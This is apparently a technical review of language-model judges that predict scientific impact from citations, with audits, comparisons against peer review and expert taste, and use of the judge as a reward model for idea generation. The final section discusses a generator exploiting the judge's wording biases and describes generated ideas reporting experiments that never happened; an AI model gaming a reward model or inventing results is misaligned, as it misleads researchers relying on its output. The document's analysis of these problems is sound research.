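Wen and colleagues ran a similar test on their own system. They added the names of ten famous laboratories, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to the description of the losing method in each pair. A system that relied on famous names should have become much less accurate, but theirs did not. This is encouraging, but reputation probably affects citations more than it affects experimental results, so a judge trained on citations is more likely to learn to rely on famous names.

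### Pairs by the same researcher or on the same topic

Tong and colleagues built two test sets that hold some of these cues constant. For the first, they took arXiv papers from 2015 to 2024 by computer scientists listed on CSRankings, a website that ranks university departments by their publications. They paired papers by the same faculty member that came out in the same quarter and shared their first two arXiv categories. In each pair, one paper has at least twice as many citations as the other and at least 12 more. They used each paper only once and got 541 pairs.

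The second set contains the 245 pairs that the team matched by text embedding. The two papers in each pair have the same first two categories and publication year, and their citation counts differ by at least 32. The typical pair has an embedding similarity of about 0.75 and a gap of 64 citations.

Training improved both Qwen3 models on both sets, by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points. A judge that had learned only which researchers, departments or broad topics get cited would have improved very little, because the two papers hardly differ in those respects. So Scientific Judge learned something beyond these cues.

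On the main test, the larger model gained 13.0 points and the smaller one gained 19.2. The smaller model therefore gained at least seven points less on the controlled pairs than on the main test. Some of its improvement on the main test may come from cues that the controlled sets remove, though the sets also differ in other ways, such as the size of the citation gaps.

Several other explanations remain. Two papers by the same professor can have different co-authors, and one might be a student's first project while the other is a collaboration with a large company. One paper might also have had a press release, a popular code library or a talk at a major conference. Two papers on image generation can have similar abstracts even if only one uses a technique that was about to become fashionable. The team also doesn't report removing surveys from either set.

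The embedding-matched papers share only a publication year, so the judge could also gain from picking the older paper, especially in recent pairs.

Neither set controls for memory, because all the papers predate Qwen3. The same-researcher set may also overlap with the training data. Tong and colleagues describe removing papers that appear in the pool for the main test, but not papers that appear in the training pairs. If some of the set's 1,082 papers were in those pairs, the trained model would have an unfair advantage over the untrained one. The effect is probably limited, since the training data has only 151,060 places for computer science papers. The embedding-matched set avoids this problem because its papers come from a pool that the team kept out of training.

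The team says the two sets make simple explanations based on author, institution or topic less likely but can't remove every bias in citations. A stronger test would combine the controls by using pairs of papers by the same researcher, on closely related topics, published after the base model's release. Few pairs would qualify, so the test would need a larger source of papers than one website's list of computer scientists.

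### Surveys and fashionable terms

Researchers can look for the cues a language model could use with a tool called a sparse autoencoder, which splits the model's internal activity into thousands of "features". Many of these features respond to a recognisable subject, such as wireless networks. *How Do LLMs Encode Scientific Quality?* (McCoubrey, Salatino and colleagues, 2026) applied this tool to two of Google's Gemma 2 models, in three set-ups.

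The researchers had the models write three-sentence summaries of computer science papers and averaged each feature over the summary. They then trained a decision tree, which sorts items through a series of yes-or-no questions, to distinguish papers in the top quarter by five-year citations from those in the bottom quarter. The tree was right 65% to 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

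The decision trees used a feature for surveys and literature reviews in all three set-ups, and surveys tended to have more citations. The trees also relied on names of technologies, including "big data" and "cloud computing". Other features seemed to reflect methods or academic language, but the researchers couldn't say exactly what these meant.

Nobody had trained the Gemma models to predict citations. The study therefore shows that a general model contains information about surveys and technologies that helps predict citations, but it doesn't show that Scientific Judge uses this information. However, citation training would probably reward a judge for using it.

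A developer could test whether the trained judge relies on a paper being a survey. They could find the internal feature that represents surveys, hold it at zero while the judge compares two papers, and count how many verdicts change. If suppressing this feature changes 20% of verdicts on pairs that contain a survey, and suppressing an unrelated feature changes 2%, the judge is using the survey feature.

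Developers can also test whether a model relies on a cue without looking inside it, by splitting the test pairs by whether the cue points to the right answer and comparing accuracy on the two groups. Suppose the paper on the more popular topic wins 60% of pairs. A judge that is right on 90% of those pairs and 55% of the others is 76% accurate overall, which hides how badly it does when the paper on the less popular topic wins. To measure popularity, a developer could follow *From Newborn to Impact*, which counts how many papers used the same keywords in the previous year.

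A difference between the two groups shows that the judge uses the cue, or something closely related to it. The judge may still be right to use it, because even an ideal forecaster would be less accurate on surprising results. Whether the difference is a problem depends on its size and on the judge's purpose. A strong preference for popular topics is less of a problem for someone who wants to know which papers will be widely cited than for someone looking for neglected ideas.

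### Style, length and wording

Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, studied 99,277 journal articles from the UK's 2021 national research assessment. They compared the articles' writing style with quality scores from ChatGPT models given only the titles and abstracts. Abstracts with longer words and sentences got higher ChatGPT scores in 23 of 34 fields, but higher expert scores in only nine.

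Longer abstracts got higher ChatGPT scores in 22 fields and lower scores in seven. Experts' scores were higher for longer abstracts in three fields and lower in 12. The data may explain part of this difference. Experts' scores for individual articles no longer exist, so the researchers gave each article its department's average score, which blurs any link between an article's style and its quality.

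These general-purpose ChatGPT models had not been trained on citation pairs. Citation training might reduce the preference for complex writing, because in several biomedical and technical fields, articles with more complex abstracts tended to have slightly fewer citations. But it could also teach a judge to favour long abstracts, even if its base model didn't. Kousha and Thelwall describe an earlier study of 4.3 million papers in which longer abstracts were associated with more citations in almost every journal.

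*Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (Thelwall, 2026) examines two open models' quality scores for 73,489 articles from 15 health and life science journals and finds that wording matters too. The word "we" appeared in 55.5% of the articles that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored above the median and 39.1% of those it scored below. Articles on viruses, genes and cells scored well, while those on questionnaires, patients and students scored badly. Many of these patterns also appeared within single journals, so differences between journals can't fully explain them.

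The low scores for questionnaires might be fair if those studies really are weaker. Thelwall avoids this question by comparing two models on the same articles. Google's Gemma 3 27B scored machine-learning research relatively higher, while GPT-OSS-120B scored research on viruses relatively higher. The two sets of scores can't both be right about the topics' relative quality, so at least one model must be biased. Neither model was trained on citations, but the same comparison would work for citation-trained judges built on different base models. If judges built on Qwen and Llama consistently scored a topic differently, the likely source would be their base models, since both were trained on the same citation pairs.

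All these results are correlations, and researchers who write "we" may also do different kinds of research from those who don't. Changing "the samples were analysed" to "we analysed the samples" and running the model again would test the effect of the wording alone, and would take very little effort.

### Ways to reduce the shortcuts

*From Newborn to Impact* describes a system meant to stop a citation predictor from relying on where a paper appeared. The system first estimates the paper's early exposure from its venue's prestige and other factors. It then predicts citations from that estimate and the paper's other features, without using the venue directly. Venue can still affect the prediction through the exposure estimate, so the system limits this reliance but doesn't remove it.

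The system also uses worst-group training, which splits papers into two groups by venue prestige and gives more weight to whichever group the model currently predicts worse. If each group starts with 50% of the weight, one step raises the worse-predicted group to about 55% and lowers the other to about 45%. Over many steps, this prevents the model from doing well overall by learning only the dominant group's patterns.

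Two-step prediction reduced the average error on a logarithmic scale from 0.78 to 0.67 on one dataset, but on the other the error was 0.71 with it and 0.70 without it. Removing worst-group training cut a score for ranking the top ten papers from 0.51 to 0.05 on the first dataset and from 0.34 to 0.01 on the second. These drops are very large, but a top-ten score depends on only a few papers. The tests also measured how well the system predicted citations and didn't check whether its predictions changed when the venue did.

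Scientific Judge never sees the venue, so this exact method would not help it. Worst-group training could help if the pairs were grouped by whether the paper on the more popular topic won. But popular topics attract more citations, so relying less on topic popularity would probably make the judge worse at predicting citations.

Removing results from the abstract stops the judge from rewarding impressive numbers. Kale and colleagues did this with citation data, as did Hoepner and colleagues, whose judge's accuracy fell by five points. Wen and colleagues told a language model to leave results out of its descriptions of each method. They also went back to the original paper for each older method, because papers often describe competing methods briefly and unfavourably.

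Automatic descriptions need checking. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, a comparison with the original papers found errors in about 8% of the descriptions and important omissions in another 4%. In one case, the language model had invented a component that the real method didn't have.

Rewriting both abstracts in the same neutral style should remove differences in wording and length. In the same study, models that predict experimental results stayed accurate after paraphrasing. Tong and colleagues report no such test for Scientific Judge. A rewrite can lose technical detail, so somebody who knows the field should compare a sample with the originals. Kousha and Thelwall suggest telling the model to ignore writing style, which is easier, but they didn't test whether it works.

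Matched test sets only detect a problem. To fix it, a developer would have to match the training pairs in the same way. Tong and colleagues used their two controlled sets for testing only, so it isn't known how a judge trained on such pairs would perform.

### A short audit

A developer with access to the base model and the trained judge could run most of these checks in a few days. The thresholds below are rough and assume test sets of the sizes given.

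1. **New papers.** Collect 400 pairs in which both papers came out after the base model's release, and test the base model and the trained judge in both orders. The judge passes if its gain is close to its gain on older papers. It fails if a gain of 13 points shrinks to two, which is about as much as chance alone can move a score on 400 pairs.
2. **Matched papers.** From the same period, collect 200 pairs by the same researcher and 200 on closely related topics. The judge passes if it still clearly beats the base model on both sets. If it does so only on unmatched pairs, it has probably learned who and what gets cited.
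3. **Equal citations.** Pair 200 surveys with research papers of the same age and citation count, and do the same for long and short abstracts and for popular and unpopular topics. A judge with no preference would pick the survey about 100 times, and chance would rarely take it outside 86 to 114. Picking the survey 150 times is a fail.
4. **Rewritten abstracts.** Run the judge twice on the original abstracts to see how often its verdict changes anyway. Then rewrite both abstracts in each pair in plain language at the same length. If 5% of verdicts change between identical runs and 7% after rewriting, the judge passes. If 20% change, and most of the changes go against the abstract that was originally longer, it fails.
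5. **Famous names.** Add a well-known laboratory's name to the less cited paper in each pair. The judge passes if accuracy stays within two or three points of its original level, and fails if it drops from 80% to 65%.

The consequences of failing a check depend on how the judge will be used. A judge that fails on new papers isn't fit for assessing new work. One that favours surveys could still help compile a reading list, but a developer should correct that bias before using the judge to reward another model's ideas.

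## Comparing citation labels with peer review, awards and expert judgement

A citation-trained judge could pass that audit and still disagree with experts, because the audit only tests whether the judge predicts citations for acceptable reasons. Whether the judge learns what experts value depends partly on how closely citations agree with expert opinion.

### Reviewers' scores and later citations

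In 2014, the chairs of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. One accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 were on both lists, so a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, returned to the experiment, which they had run themselves. They treated each reviewer's score as a sum of three parts:

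score = f + b + e

Here *f* is the opinion of the paper that all reviewers share, *b* is how generous the reviewer is in general, and *e* is the reviewer's personal opinion of this paper. The variance of *f* was 1.28 and that of *e* was 1.27, so once generosity is removed, about half of the variation in scores comes from opinions that other reviewers don't share.

They then looked up the citations of 414 accepted papers seven years later. The correlation between a paper's average score and the logarithm of its citations was 0.051, with a standard error of 0.049, so the true correlation could easily be zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, higher scores went with more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

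The result for accepted papers is partly due to selection, which leaves papers with fairly similar scores. Suppose scores and log citations had a correlation of 0.2 across all submissions, and the committee accepted the top quarter by score. The correlation among accepted papers would fall to about 0.1, which is consistent with the data. If the correlation across all submissions were 0.5, it would fall to about 0.27, which is inconsistent with the data. So reviewers' scores may predict citations a little, but they can't predict them well.

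Disagreement among reviewers also limits how well any judge can match their scores. The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.55, so even a perfect measure of the quality both were trying to assess could correlate at only about 0.74 (the square root of 0.55) with one committee's scores.

Similar evidence comes from biomedicine, where experts recommend published articles on a platform called H1 Connect. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for post-publication research evaluation*, asked language models to separate articles with at least three recommendations from articles in the same journal issue with none. The better models were right more than 80% of the time. Accuracy fell below 50% when the models had to predict whether an expert had rated an article good, very good or excellent, a task where guessing gives 33%. The models' verdicts correlated only moderately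 with citations. Showing the models similar articles with the experts' verdicts sometimes improved their agreement with experts, but didn't consistently strengthen the correlation with citations.

Agreement with experts also depends on the field. Wu and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Thelwall and Yaghi, who compared ChatGPT's quality scores with average scores for university departments in the UK's 2021 research assessment. The two sets of scores were generally positively correlated, most strongly in the physical and health sciences.

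### Testing a citation-trained judge on other verdicts

Tong and colleagues tested Scientific Judge on two kinds of label that were not used in its training: reviewers' scores for submissions to the ICLR conference from 2017 to 2026, and Altmetric scores, which summarise how much attention a paper gets online. The table gives order-swap accuracy.

| Model | ICLR review scores (611 pairs) | Altmetric scores (599 pairs) |
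|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 65.3% | 70.5% |
| Scientific Judge (Qwen3-4B) | 79.4% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 76.8% | 78.1% |
| Scientific Judge (Qwen3-30B) | 88.5% | 86.3% |

Citation training improved the larger model by 11.8 percentage points on review scores, almost as much as the 13.0 points it gained on citations. Answering more consistently when the papers swap places could explain some of the review-score gain, but not all of it. The untrained model's order-swap accuracy was 76.8%, so its ordinary accuracy is at most 88.4%, while the trained model's is at least 88.5%. Greater consistency could explain the whole Altmetric gain, because the untrained model's ordinary accuracy there could be as high as 89.1% and the trained model's as low as 86.3%.

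The 88.5% figure overstates how closely the judge agrees with reviewers, because each ICLR pair compares a paper from the top tenth of ratings with one from the bottom tenth. If a judge's scores had a correlation of 0.45 with reviewers' ratings, and both followed a bell curve, it would pick the higher-rated paper in about 89% of such pairs but only about 65% of random pairs. A conference chair mostly has to decide about papers in the middle, which this test leaves out.

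Altmetric scores measure attention rather than expert opinion. People share papers because they are surprising, useful or about a popular topic, and some of these qualities also attract citations. Success on this test suggests that the judge can recognise what gets attention. That is useful for forecasting, but it is no reason to trust the judge's assessments of quality.

### Several labels for the same papers

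Labels are easier to compare when they apply to the same texts. Spangher and colleagues gave ICLR papers three labels: whether the conference accepted the paper, whether it chose the paper for an oral or spotlight presentation, and how the paper's citation count ranked against those of other papers from the same venue and year.

Experts' selections, such as prizes and spotlights, were the easiest preferences to put into words, and community votes were the hardest. The part of a preference that written criteria missed tended to be larger in fields where more people took part in the judgment. Human annotators linked this part to work that was novel, surprising or clearly written. A developer may therefore be able to imitate a prize jury fairly well with a good rubric, while a model that predicts citations has more to gain from learning directly from examples.

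Spangher and colleagues also found that the more a preference model emphasised written criteria, the more it lost of the unwritten part of people's preferences, but emphasising the unwritten part didn't make it lose the written criteria. This is a reason to train on the labels first and add a rubric later, if at all.

The three labels aren't independent, since an oral presentation gives a paper a larger audience and probably more citations. They are most informative where they disagree. Suppose the more cited paper is also the reviewers' choice in 700 of 1,000 pairs. A judge picks that paper in 90% of those pairs, and in the other 300 it picks the more cited paper 80% of the time. It will agree with citations on 87% of all pairs and with reviewers on 69%. But when the two labels conflict, it picks the reviewers' choice only one time in five, so the 69% is weak evidence that it has learned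 what reviewers value. Anyone with the ICLR labels could test Scientific Judge this way by pairing rarely cited oral papers with highly cited papers that weren't chosen for a talk.

An overall review score also mixes several qualities. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) isolates soundness by labelling 1,099 research proposals, reconstructed from ICLR submissions, with only the reviewers' soundness scores. This would be a demanding test for a citation-trained judge, because citation counts barely predict whether a finding will replicate.

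### Training reviews towards citations

Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, start from reviewers' judgments and then train a model to depart from them. They first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to write reviews like those on OpenReview, the site that hosts ICLR's reviews. They then used GRPO to reward it when its rating, from 1 to 10, matched the paper's citations:

reward = 10 − 1.8 × |rating − min(10, citations/5)| + bonus

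The bonus is 4 if the paper has more than 150 citations and the model rates it at least 7, and 0 otherwise. Rewards below 1 count as 1.

| Citations | Target rating | Reward for a rating of 4 | Reward for a rating of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 10 | 2.8 |
| 40 | 8 | 2.8 | 10 |
| 50 | 10 | 1 | 6.4 |
| 200 | 10 | 1 | 10.4 |

A paper needs only 50 citations to reach the top target, whatever its subfield, and Rasool and colleagues acknowledge that they don't normalise by field.

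ReviewGuard's headline result concerns papers that a conference rejected and another venue later published. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.776 with citations, compared with 0.492 for the original reviewers' ratings. But the test used only the 1,000 most cited of 2,365 such papers, and an editor can't know in advance which rejected papers those will be. A further 7,888 rejected papers had no match among later publications, so they weren't among the 2,365. The result therefore shows how well ReviewGuard ranks rejected papers that were later published and relatively well cited, but the test didn't measure how well it finds them among all rejected papers.

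On all 2,365 papers, ReviewGuard's correlation fell to 0.612. Rasool and colleagues attribute the drop to noise among papers with few citations. This is plausible because the last hundred of the selected papers averaged 5.8 citations, so most of the papers below them must have had about five or fewer. On the 1,000 most cited accepted papers, ReviewGuard's correlation was 0.427, compared with 0.18 for reviewers.

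Some of these figures are hard to reconcile. Rasool and colleagues divide the 1,000 rejected papers into ten groups by citations. The reviewers' average rating was 5.32 in the most cited group and 5.06 in the least cited. If the ratings had a correlation of 0.492 with citations, those two averages should be more than one and a half standard deviations apart. A gap of 0.26 could be that large only if nearly all the papers had almost identical ratings, yet the examples in the paper range from 4.75 to 6.33. The reviewers' true correlation is probably much lower. A lower correlation would make ReviewGuard's lead larger, but the inconsistency also makes the other numbers harder to trust.

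The same caution applies to the claim that ReviewGuard "rescues" 10.2% of highly cited rejected papers, compared with 1.8% for reviewers. A rescue means a rating of at least 7, and ReviewGuard's ratings for the 1,000 papers are about one point higher than the reviewers' on average. A more generous reviewer rescues more papers, whether good or bad. A fairer test would have the reviewers and the model each pick the same number of papers, then compare how many of their picks became highly cited. In a test close to this, which sorts the 2,365 papers by rating, ReviewGuard's top 40% contain 13.6 percentage points more of the total citations than the reviewers' top 40%.

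ReviewGuard probably predicts citations better than reviewers' ratings do, which isn't surprising, since it was trained to predict them and the reviewers weren't trying to. A reviewer may reject a paper because its experiments don't support its claims. If the researchers then fix the experiments and the paper becomes famous, the rejection may still have been right. An editor could use ReviewGuard to choose which rejections deserve a second look, but shouldn't use its rating to overrule a reviewer who has found an error.

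### Awards, patents and downloads

People respond to research in more ways than citing and reviewing it. In SciImpact, Zhu and colleagues assembled 215,928 pairs from 19 fields, using seven signals: citations, awards, references in patents, mentions in news and social media, stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, and downloads of datasets and of AI models. The table shows ordinary accuracy, not order-swap accuracy.

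| Signal | Qwen3-4B, untrained | Qwen3-4B, trained on all seven | OpenAI's o4-mini, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 63.0% | 69.9% | 68.8% |
| Awards | 68.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |
| Patents | 54.9% | 64.0% | 60.4% |
| Media | 58.7% | 72.0% | 62.7% |
| Code | 57.3% | 62.6% | 65.8% |
| Datasets | 56.0% | 63.0% | 58.9% |
| Models | 54.1% | 64.4% | 55.7% |
| Average | 58.9% | 68.5% | 64.2% |

Training a separate copy of the small model on each signal raised the average only to 63.2%, so joint training added another five points. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the separate copies averaged 54.2% and the joint model 66.4%. Zhu and colleagues take this to mean that the signals complement each other, but the joint model could also have done better because it saw several times as many pairs. Training one model on mixed signals and another on the same number of pairs from a single signal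 would separate the two explanations.

Awards were by far the easiest signal to predict. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because a small committee has more consistent preferences than a whole research community, which fits the finding that written criteria capture experts' selections best. But memorization may explain part of the result, since language models' training data contains a great deal about Nobel Prizes. The trained models averaged 89.8% accuracy when comparing a Nobel Prize-winning paper with another paper by the same scientist, and 74.8% on best-paper awards, which are less famous.

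The experiment doesn't show whether a model trained only on citations can recognise award-winning work, because each copy of the model was tested only on the signal it was trained on. Testing the citation-trained copy on the award pairs would answer this with little extra work. Best-paper awards would make the better test, since committees usually choose the winners before the papers have gathered citations.

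Some tests whose names suggest expert judgement are based on citation data. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores papers from six disciplines on an "Academic Taste Index". Citations make up 29.5% of the index, the journal's standing 15.3%, and the size and international spread of the team 10.1%. The weights depend on how well each component predicts citations or journal standing. A model that reproduces this index has learned bibliometrics, so its score provides little evidence about whether experts would agree with it.

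### Learning one researcher's taste

Citations combine the choices of thousands of people, but a researcher choosing a project may want something that most of them would ignore. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a separate reward model for each of two doctoral researchers, using that person's ratings of AI-generated ideas. Each researcher rated 2,000 ideas, five for each of 400 research requests. They also trained three reward models on ratings from language models, and tested all five models on ideas for 80 requests kept out of training.

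| Source of the training ratings | Agreement with researcher 1 | Agreement with researcher 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| Researcher 2 | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

Each researcher's own model did best, but the other researcher's was only two to five points behind. The two researchers seem to share most of their taste, and both differ much more from the language models. That larger difference isn't entirely due to taste, because the models trained on AI ratings also received a literature review and the two researchers' models didn't.

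Gu and colleagues then used the reward models to train idea generators. One researcher preferred their own generator's idea to one from GPT-4.1 in 19 of 30 comparisons, and the other did in 17 of 30. These results are encouraging but could well be due to chance.

Few researchers will rate 2,000 ideas. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms for only 15 comparisons each. Their system scores every proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth, then learns how much weight each researcher gives them. Suppose proposal A scores two points higher on novelty, proposal B scores two points higher on generality, and their other scores are equal. With weights of 0.6 for novelty and 0.3 for generality, A leads by 0.6. If the weights are swapped, B leads by the same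 margin, so two researchers can agree on every score and still prefer different proposals.

The "hindsight" in the title refers to the way the system learns how to score proposals and what weights to start from. A student model is given only what was known when somebody could have made the proposal. A teacher model also gets later information, such as results and citations, and uses it to work out why the student went wrong. The teacher then rewrites the student's instructions, and the system discards any revision that gives away the outcome or fails to help on other proposals. After training, the student runs without the teacher.

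On ten further comparisons per researcher, the system scored 0.693 on a version of order-swap accuracy that weights confident choices more heavily. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.479 when given the same 15 comparisons in its prompt. But the system already scored 0.680 before it had seen any of the researcher's own choices, so the improvement from personalisation amounts to about one of the 70 test pairs.

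Fan and colleagues also tried Scientific Judge as the starting point, and that version scored 0.644 after the same 15 comparisons. A citation-based starting point may suit these researchers less well, but a difference of three or four pairs is weak evidence.

Two of the seven researchers made opposite choices on some of the same pairs. On those pairs, a judge that gives everyone the same answer must be wrong about one of the two researchers. Labels from individual researchers can correct this kind of error in a way that more citation data can't.

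### Expert judgments of untested proposals

Unlike published papers, research proposals have to be judged without results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) collected expert opinions on AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each question's proposals. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

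Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals for the same question they preferred only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68%, counting only judgments in which the researcher felt strongly confident. Some of the initial disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread the proposal.

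The final test contains 92 pairs whose scores differ by at least two points. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of the labels. The best AI model they tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%, and most of the others scored close to chance. Each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, and newer models may well do better.

Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Given its overall score, it must have been right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. When the team removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. So part of the gap between models and researchers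 comes from how the models interpret the task.

None of these models had been trained on citation pairs for the test. Running Scientific Judge and its base model on the 92 pairs would be one of the most direct ways to find out whether training on citations brings a model closer to expert judgment of new ideas. With so few pairs, only a large improvement would be convincing.

Expert labels of this quality take a long time to produce. The researchers worked through five questions at a time, spending 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion on each set. The four researchers spent a combined 90 hours on 45 questions, or about one hour for each pair in the final test. At that rate, labelling a dataset the size of SciJudgeBench would take more than 700,000 hours.

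### Choosing a label

| What the judge is for | Better label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which papers researchers will take up | Citations | They measure this directly, and there are enough of them to train on |
| Screening out weak submissions | Reviewers' scores, especially for soundness | Reviewers recognise poor papers fairly well, and citations reveal little about errors |
| Picking the best of many good papers | Awards, alongside citations over many years | Reviewers' scores hardly predict which accepted papers matter later |
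| Finding work that people use outside research | Patents, code stars and downloads | Many users never write a paper in which to cite it |
| Suggesting projects to one researcher | That researcher's own ratings | People with the same information can want different things |
| Funding untested proposals | Experts' judgments after discussion | The proposals have no results, and a first opinion is close to a coin toss |

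A developer with a small budget for expert labels should probably spend it on a test set first. About a hundred carefully discussed pairs are too few to train a judge from scratch, but they can reveal a large disagreement between the judge and experts before anybody relies on it.

With several hundred more pairs, the developer could train on citations and then fine-tune on the expert labels, much as Anthropic did with public votes and hand-labelled pairs. The expert pairs should include many in which the less cited paper is better, because a judge trained on citations gets those wrong.

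## Using the model to reward generated research ideas

Scientific Judge was trained to compare the abstracts of finished papers, but as a reward model it compares untested ideas written by another model, which is rewarded when its ideas win.

Judging generated ideas is harder than judging published papers. The judge can't rely on reported results, because any results in the abstract of an untested idea are invented. The comparisons are also closer. In the main SciJudgeBench test, one paper in each pair has at least twice as many citations as the other, whereas eight follow-ups to the same paper by the same model may differ very little in expected impact. And researchers didn't write the training papers to win Scientific Judge's comparisons, but a generator is rewarded for doing so. If published papers with "a general framework" in their abstracts tend to get more citations, the phrase helps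 predict citations. Once a generator is rewarded for using it, it will use the phrase for narrow ideas too, and the phrase will no longer help predict citations.

### How Scientific Thinker learns

Tong and colleagues trained two versions of Scientific Thinker, starting from Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters. Both used the 4-billion-parameter Scientific Judge as the reward model. The seed papers for training were 4,000 highly cited papers from January to July 2025.

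Scientific Thinker writes the titles and abstracts of eight follow-up studies for each seed paper. The judge makes all 28 possible comparisons between them, and each idea's reward is:

reward = wins / 7

An idea that beats five of the other seven earns 0.71. GRPO then compares each reward with the average for all eight ideas, as it did when training the judge. One pass through the seed papers produces 32,000 ideas and 112,000 comparisons.

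The eight ideas share 28 wins, so their average reward is always 0.5 and can't be used to tell whether the ideas are getting better. The rewards are also never all equal, because no idea can win exactly 3.5 comparisons. If four ideas win four comparisons each and the other four win three, GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1, although only one win separates the two groups. When the ideas are about equally good, these advantages reflect random error and the judge's consistent biases, such as favoring certain wording. Training on thousands of seed papers mostly averages out the random error but not the biases.

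The penalty for drifting away from the original model is also 30 times weaker than in the judge's training (0.001 compared with 0.03), so Scientific Thinker can move further towards whatever the judge rewards.

### What the win rates measure

Tong and colleagues compared the trained generator with the original by having both propose one idea for each of 200 new seed papers from the same months and another 200 from August to December 2025. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro then voted on which idea was better. The table shows how often the trained 30-billion-parameter generator beat its original version.

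| Seed papers | Rewarded by Scientific Judge | Rewarded by the same model without citation training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–July 2025 | 81.5% | 73.0% | 8.5 points |
| August–December 2025 | 83.0% | 70.5% | 12.5 points |

The smaller generator, also rewarded by Scientific Judge, won 76.5% and 76.0% of its comparisons.

If training had no effect, the win rate would be about 50%. Training without any citation data produced most of the rise above 50% (23 of 31.5 points on the first set and 20.5 of 33 on the second). The extra gain from citation training is probably real, since chance in the choice of 400 seed papers would rarely produce a gap this large. However, a second training run might give a different figure.

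An ordinary language model may work so well as a reward model because the evaluators are also language models and get the same prompt. In both training and evaluation, Tong and colleagues ask which paper has more citations, so Scientific Thinker is tested on the question it was trained on, but with different models answering.

The panel's majority vote was right on 84.4% of SciJudgeBench pairs. But those were pairs of real papers, some famous enough for the models to recall, so the figure doesn't measure how well the panel can rank invented ones.

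One seed paper argues that a common kind of reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model can already do. The original generator proposed making the model's answers more varied before this training. Scientific Thinker proposed a bonus during training for exploring unlikely but promising solutions. All three evaluators chose the second idea. GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 predicted that other researchers would find it easier to adopt, and Gemini 3 Pro described it as "better-branded". In a second example, about financial reasoning, GLM-5 mentioned "alignment with current research trends". These are sensible reasons to expect citations, but they have little to do with whether the method works. Both generators also described successful experiments that never took place, so this problem existed before training with the reward.

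Scientific Thinker's ideas also beat those from GPT-5.2 in 61.0% of comparisons and those from GLM-5 in 58.5%, but beat Gemini 3 Pro's in only 43.0%. Its average win rate was 54.2%, up from 30.3% before training. The three models that generated the competing ideas were also on the judging panel, so any bias toward their own ideas would have lowered Scientific Thinker's win rates.

Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has carried out the ideas, and they suggest trying some of them.

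### Ideas before and after the experiments

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had already run such a test on another system's ideas in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas for new ways of prompting language models. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written 19. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about it. Reviewers then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. In an earlier study, similar reviewers had scored the ideas alone. All scores are out of 10.

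| | Expert ideas, before | Expert ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Reviewers scored the AI ideas above the experts' ideas on every measure before the experiments and below them on every measure afterwards. The final gap isn't statistically significant when each idea counts once, but the AI ideas' scores clearly fell further than the experts' did. Reviewers had often assumed that a method would work, and the experiments let them see weak results, missing comparisons with earlier methods and heavy computing requirements. In six AI projects, the researchers had replaced a proposed human evaluation with an automatic one, but leaving those projects out didn't change the conclusions.

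Like the first group of reviewers, the panel that judged Scientific Thinker saw only untested ideas. Scientific Thinker's ideas may hold up better, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model and Scientific Judge learned from papers with real outcomes. But Si and colleagues found that scores before the experiments were mostly weak predictors of scores afterwards. For the AI ideas, higher excitement scores beforehand even went with somewhat lower ones afterwards. Scientific Thinker's 81.5% win rate could therefore shrink a great deal, or disappear, once people try the ideas. Si and colleagues' study covered only 43 projects, all about prompting, so it can't show how large the drop would be elsewhere.

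### Selecting ideas with MIRAI

A citation predictor can also improve ideas without further training, by picking the best from a large batch. Li and Jacobson built a pipeline in which Claude Haiku 4.5 writes a new title and abstract by combining an influential paper from 2016–2021 with a 2026 paper that MIRAI predicts will be influential. The pipeline produces 32 proposals this way and keeps the one that MIRAI scores highest.

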